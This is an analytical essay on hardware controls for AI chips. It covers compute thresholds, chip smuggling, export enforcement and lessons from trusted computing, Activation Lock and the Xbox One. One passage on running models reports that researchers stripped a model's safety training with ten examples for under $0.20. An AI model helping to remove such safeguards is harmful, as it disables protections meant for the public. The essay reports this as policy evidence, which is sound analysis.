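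Ansari lists several shortcuts. Adapting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. (The teacher's training would still exceed the threshold, so a working meter would detect it.) Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, with connections much slower than those inside a data centre. It is unclear whether that method can keep up with the most advanced training. If it can, Ansari warns, large runs might stop being physically detectable within a decade.

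Running a model takes even less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that free tools let people run smaller open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on consumer hardware without a cloud provider monitoring them. Gomes cites a study in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples for less than \$0.20. They did this to both an open model and a closed one, which they accessed through its developer's service, so keeping model files secret doesn't prevent this.

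Gomes concludes that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives people to places where nobody can see them, and proposes hardware controls such as flexHEG as part of the answer. The conclusion is plausible, and the smuggling market supports it. But the proposed controls leave open the gap that Gomes describes. A guard processor beside a data-centre chip has no effect on a model small enough to run on a gaming PC, and Gomes accepts that older hardware is an unsolved part of the transition.

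### How much coverage is enough?

A regulator trying to detect the largest training runs can tolerate many scattered gaps. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, that one job would occupy about 480,000 H100s for a month, or nearly three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips. Few groups could assemble that much in secret. For this purpose, leaving out Google's TPUs would be a far worse gap than missing every smuggled chip. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a reporting rule for those five would cover most of it without any new feature in the chips. Epoch AI's public map of data centres also shows outsiders 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global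 AI compute.

One Chinese broker reportedly arranged an order of 2,400 chips. If they were H100s, they could reach a compute threshold as low as the EU's in about four months.

Average coverage is a poor measure of export enforcement, which depends on reaching smuggled chips. These make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so a control could cover the other 97% and still miss every chip it was meant to find. It doesn't have to find them all, though. Feldgoise told Tavenner that stopping all smuggling is impossible and that the aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and a check at any of those steps could expose a ring.

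If a central registry lists every exported chip and each chip is required to report regularly, a batch that never reports is a lead for investigators, even though the formula counts those chips as unchecked. Nobody could do this with PCs, because no verifier knew which PCs should have been reporting. Rented chips hardly matter if the export rule is meant to keep hardware out of China, but if it is meant to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models, renting could undo much of what the border controls achieve.

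Stopping every misuse is the hardest goal, because one uncovered machine is enough for someone to misuse a model. Suppose 100 people independently try to do so and a control has a 99% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that it stops them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and the real figure would be lower because they would seek out uncovered machines. Regulators could try to extend the controls to smaller computers and smaller jobs, but Ansari cites a warning by Puri that lowering computing thresholds far enough to catch small dangerous models would seriously disrupt harmless academic and business work. It would also bring chip controls to the home PCs that the early draft of the Chip Security Act deliberately excluded.

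## How far the comparison with personal computers holds

An early draft of the Chip Security Act left home PCs out, yet PCs supply much of the evidence about how hardware controls turn out. Anyone who uses that evidence to predict what will happen with AI chips is relying on an argument from analogy:

1. Controls on AI chips use the same mechanisms as trusted computing did on PCs, phones and disc players.
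2. The people who set the rules, and the people bound by them, have similar motives.
3. Those mechanisms and motives caused the earlier outcomes, such as backlash, circumvention and lock-in.
4. Similar outcomes are therefore likely with AI chips.

The first premise is mostly true. Signed firmware, attestation and expiring licences all have close precedents on the PC, as Rohlf's comparison with DRM implies, though location checks by timing and visits from inspectors do not. But similar mechanisms don't guarantee similar outcomes. The think tank CNAS treats the Clipper chip as a warning and the security module in Apple's iPhone as a model, even though it puts both in the same broad class of hardware controls.

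The second premise holds for owners, who in both cases want full use of something they paid for. It holds less well for the people setting the rules. A film studio wanted to sell more films, whereas a government may want to keep computing power from a foreign army. Even Anderson reported a "mildly charitable view" from Roger Needham, who directed Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham thought it was sometimes right to constrain a machine's user, for example to stop people tampering with a car's odometer before selling the car. An AI control meant for public safety is closer to an odometer seal, which protects the next buyer, than to DRM.

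The third premise is the weakest. Business PCs carried TPMs for about 18 years before games companies began to demand them, so the mechanism alone had very little effect. The demand came once a verifier had a strong reason to make it and most players could comply.

### What is different about AI chips

Few manufacturers make advanced chips, so a repeat of the PC's long coverage gaps is less likely. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making these chips in 2023, which makes a chip registry easier to enforce than one for goods that many factories produce. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, quotes an argument from CNAS that a few allied countries could get the controls built into every cutting-edge chip. But having so few manufacturers also leaves buyers with few alternatives, which makes lock-in and foreign distrust more likely.

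AI chips also sit in data centres, which inspectors can visit, whereas nobody could have checked millions of living rooms for altered DVD players. Circumvention is therefore less likely to go undetected, at least where inspectors can get in. Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but cites Brundage and colleagues, who think the most demanding kind, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible. Simple deception can also defeat a visit. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

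Circumvention is more likely because the chips are highly valuable and governments are involved. Rohlf expects anyone trying to evade an export control to spend far more than people spend unlocking iPhones. A government can buy many chips to experiment on, and Rohlf assumes it will also try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. Rohlf therefore wants the cost of an attack to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. CNAS agrees that commercial designs need a lot of hardening against such attackers.

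But the high price of AI chips also leaves more money for protection. The Trusted Computing Group had to keep the TPM's cost to about a dollar, while adding 1% to the price of a \$30,000 AI chip would pay for \$300 of security hardware. Even if some capable chips lack the mechanism, it can still expose a training run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, so Rohlf goes too far in saying that there is "no protection at all" unless every capable chip has it.

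A public-safety purpose may not soften the backlash, since Clipper had one and still failed. CNAS makes a better case for chip controls by comparing them with what it takes to be the alternatives, blanket export bans or intrusive surveillance of AI users. A buyer who would otherwise get no chips has less reason to object to a location check.

Finally, owners replace AI chips quickly. The forecasting essay estimates that chipmakers would take three to five years to reproduce the computing capacity of the major data centres, and that Nvidia introduces a new design every one to two years. Such fast turnover makes long coverage gaps less likely and gives engineers regular chances to fix flaws that software can't fix. Gomes cautions, however, that older chips would stay in use for years.

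### Anderson's 2003 forecasts, scored

The argument from history is a forecast, so it helps to know how accurate earlier forecasts of this kind were. Anderson's August 2003 FAQ is a good test because it is specific, widely read and old enough to check.

| Forecast | Date given | Record to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching trusted computing off may become "simply intolerable" | 2008 | It cost little in 2008, but now costs some players their games | Wrong on the date, partly right later |
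| Shopping online without a trusted machine might be inconvenient | 2013 | Never true of PCs, though some phone apps refuse unapproved systems | Wrong on the date, partly right later |
| The security chip may move inside the main processor | "In a few years" | Built-in TPMs are now common | Right, but slow |
| Cheating at games could become harder | None | Publishers began requiring TPMs in 2021 | Probably right |
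| Courts and police will have documents deleted from people's machines | None | A few e-book cases, no general system on PCs | Mostly wrong |
| People will rent software and media instead of buying them | None | Subscriptions are normal, mostly without TPMs | Right outcome, wrong cause |
| Volunteers will lose their motivation to write free software | Once most new PCs have the technology | Free software has kept growing | Wrong |
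| Viruses and spam will continue | None | They have | Right |

The forecast about the processor took about a decade to come true. Intel began offering a built-in TPM in 2013, and Ansari notes that modern processors also include the protected memory Anderson described.

Anderson warned that courts could order electronic books to be "unpublished". In 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the seller had no right to sell them. Amazon apologised and promised not to do it again, except in certain cases such as a court order. Anderson also expected deletion to begin with a police order against an indecent picture of a child, with PCs deleting or reporting such files. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to its cloud storage against a list of known child abuse images. It dropped the plan the following year after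 security researchers and privacy groups protested. Some of what Anderson predicted may not have happened partly because people took his warnings seriously.

The forecast about rented media is the most useful for AI chips. Anderson imagined cheap CDs that would play only three times. Instead, Apple dropped copy protection in 2009 from the music it sold, and streaming services later made renting normal with little more than a password and a server. Companies had found an easier way to get the regular income they wanted. Governments that want to control AI could likewise find that customer records or cloud contracts are enough, without building controls into the chips.

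For Anderson's prediction about free software to come true, most PCs had to have the technology, approved software had to need a certificate that cost money, and this had to discourage programmers. If each of these steps had a 70% chance, all three would happen only about a third of the time. The first step happened, and something like the second happened on some devices. TiVo's video recorders, for instance, ran Linux but would not run modified versions of it. Programmers responded in 2007 with a new licence that restricted the practice, and they kept writing free software. Linux now runs most servers and, inside Android, most phones.

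Anderson was better at predicting what companies would want than when or how they would get it. Many of his forecasts also say "may" or "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong. The forecasting essay estimates about a 50% chance that the United States will enact location checks for exported AI chips before 2028, a 25% chance that the EU will require some form of hardware control before 2029, and a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty involving such controls by 2030. The essay acknowledges that these estimates rest largely on intuition, but they will be much easier to score than Anderson's.

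### Phone locks and phone theft

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It ties an iPhone to its owner's Apple account, and Apple's servers won't let anyone set the phone up again without the owner's password, even after a thief has wiped it. The lock was opt-in at first but was on by default from September 2014, according to eWeek.

In August 2014 California passed a law requiring such a "kill switch" on new smartphones from July 2015. Phones had to come with it switched on, but owners could turn it off (Morgan Lewis, *California's new kill switch law targets smartphone thieves*, 2014). Phone networks had argued that hackers might use it to disable phones, including those of emergency workers, and the bill had failed at its first attempt.

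The early figures looked excellent. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) reported that in the lock's first year, iPhone thefts fell by a quarter in New York and by 40% in San Francisco. Consumer Reports estimated that US smartphone thefts fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. These falls came before California's law took effect, so the law can't have caused them, though the prospect of a law may have encouraged Apple to introduce the lock.

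How much of the drop in thefts the lock caused is also disputed. DeGrasse, in *Does the kill switch work?*, describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of iPhone thefts in four cities. Thefts ended up much lower in San Francisco and Oakland but roughly unchanged in Austin and Seattle. The same phones, with the same lock, were sold in all four cities, so something else must explain at least part of the difference.

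The most careful early study, the UK Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014), found a much smaller effect. It compared daily thefts of iPhones and Samsung phones in London before and after the lock arrived. By January 2014, there were 3 to 15 fewer iPhone thefts a day than the existing trend predicted. Londoners reported almost 100,000 stolen phones in 2013, and more than half of stolen phones were iPhones, so the drop was roughly 2% to 11% of iPhone thefts. The data covered only the lock's first few months, when thieves were still learning about it, and police had also stepped up patrols that year.

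Reported phone thefts in London fell by about another 20% in 2015, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's analysis of police data. But they later rose, from 64,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. By then the lock was nearly universal. Apple told a parliamentary committee in its *Written Evidence* (2025) that over 90% of British users had switched on the feature that activates it.

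Apple's explanation was that thieves strip locked phones for parts, which can together be worth more than the phone. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the companies had offered no evidence for this. Police estimated that 78% of stolen phones later connected to networks abroad. A phone in pieces can't do that, but a connection doesn't prove that anyone got past the lock. One MP accused Apple of acting slowly because every stolen phone leads to a new sale. Apple rejected the accusation, and had already extended the lock to spare parts in October 2024.

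In June 2026 London's police announced that Apple had strengthened the lock worldwide and would share information about stolen phones. The police had threatened to ask for a law if Apple didn't act. The Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports 39,793 thefts from January to August, 19% fewer than a year earlier. But thefts from January to May were already down 20.6%, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, so they didn't fall noticeably faster after the announcement. Police had also made hundreds of arrests. Thieves were increasingly tricking or threatening victims into giving up their passwords.

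Activation locks have probably prevented many thefts, but fewer than the first headlines implied, and Apple has had to keep improving them for 13 years. People could similarly get around controls on AI chips. A smuggler who can't break a licensing system might set up a shell company, which CNAS says can cost only a few thousand dollars, and apply for a licence.

### A console that held for twelve years

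Microsoft's Xbox One, launched in 2013, is the best counterexample to the broken locks on films and processors. Chen (2019), who worked on its security, explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* how Microsoft had protected it, and said that nobody had hacked it to enable piracy or cheating in almost six years. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarizes another of Chen's talks, compares the task to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory. The Xbox's designers had to treat the owner as the threat, whereas a PC's designers protect the owner from outsiders.

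Microsoft assumed that attackers would sometimes succeed and limited what they would gain. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, explains that each layer of the console's software had its own protection and the keys changed between versions. Someone who broke one version could not use that break to decrypt or run later updates and games. The studios had tried something similar with Blu-ray discs, but their replacement keys often failed within days.

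Microsoft could update all the important code except the start-up code built permanently into the processor. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to defeat it. According to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026), Microsoft can't fix the flaw with software, but the attack is difficult, requires modifying the console, and works only on the 2013 model. Microsoft had released its next generation of consoles in 2020, so the lock held past the years when it mattered most commercially.

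Good engineering may not be the only reason the Xbox stayed secure for so long. Microsoft let hobbyists run their own programs in a developer mode, and many of the console's games were also available on PCs, so attackers had less to gain from breaking its security. An AI chip that has to stay secure for five years would need to last less than half as long as the Xbox did, but it would face much richer attackers.

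### Which proposals resemble the locks that worked

With both the phone lock and the Xbox, owners got something they wanted, the devices relied on a central server, and the maker kept updating them.

| | What the owner gets | Central server | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Lock | Protection against theft | Apple's | Frequent |
| Xbox One | Games and online play | Microsoft's | Needed for new games |
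| Location checks | Possibly easier export approval | Timing servers | Possible, but not automatic |
| Expiring licences | Permission to keep using the chip | The licensing authority's | Can be a condition of renewal |
| flexHEG | A way to prove claims to others | Depends on the rules | Possibly compulsory |

Expiring licences match on the second and third features. CNAS counts forced updates as an advantage because the maker could fix new flaws even on the chips of unwilling owners. But the owner gains nothing new. Mistakes would also matter more. Malwarebytes' *Stolen iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) warns that stronger locks could make an innocent person's phone unusable if somebody wrongly reports it as stolen. It calls the lack of a transparent way to appeal a notable concern. A wrongly refused licence could likewise make a data centre unusable.

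Central servers have less power over AI chips than over consoles. An Xbox that never connects to Microsoft's servers misses online play and new downloads. An AI chip can train models for months without anything from Nvidia, so an owner with something to hide can stay offline. A location check then gets no reply, but the chip keeps working. Only something like an expiring licence would make the chip depend on the server, and the owner would then have to connect to keep the chip working.

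An anti-theft lock for AI chips would be the closest match to Activation Lock, and honest data centres might welcome one. But it would do little against smuggling, which CNAS says typically starts with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, because that buyer would hold the password.

The designers of flexHEG have tried hardest to offer the owner some benefit. Petrie and colleagues say that users could have the guarantee processor verify any claim they choose about their chips. An AI company could, for example, assure a hospital that nobody had copied its records, or encrypt a model so that only certain other chips could run it. It is doubtful that customers would pay for this. The forecasting essay argues that chipmakers would already have invested more in tamper protection if the commercial incentives were strong. In November 2024, two funders gave flexHEG projects about \$4 million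 and a team demonstrated an early prototype. But the essay, written around the start of 2026, found no active flexHEG projects.
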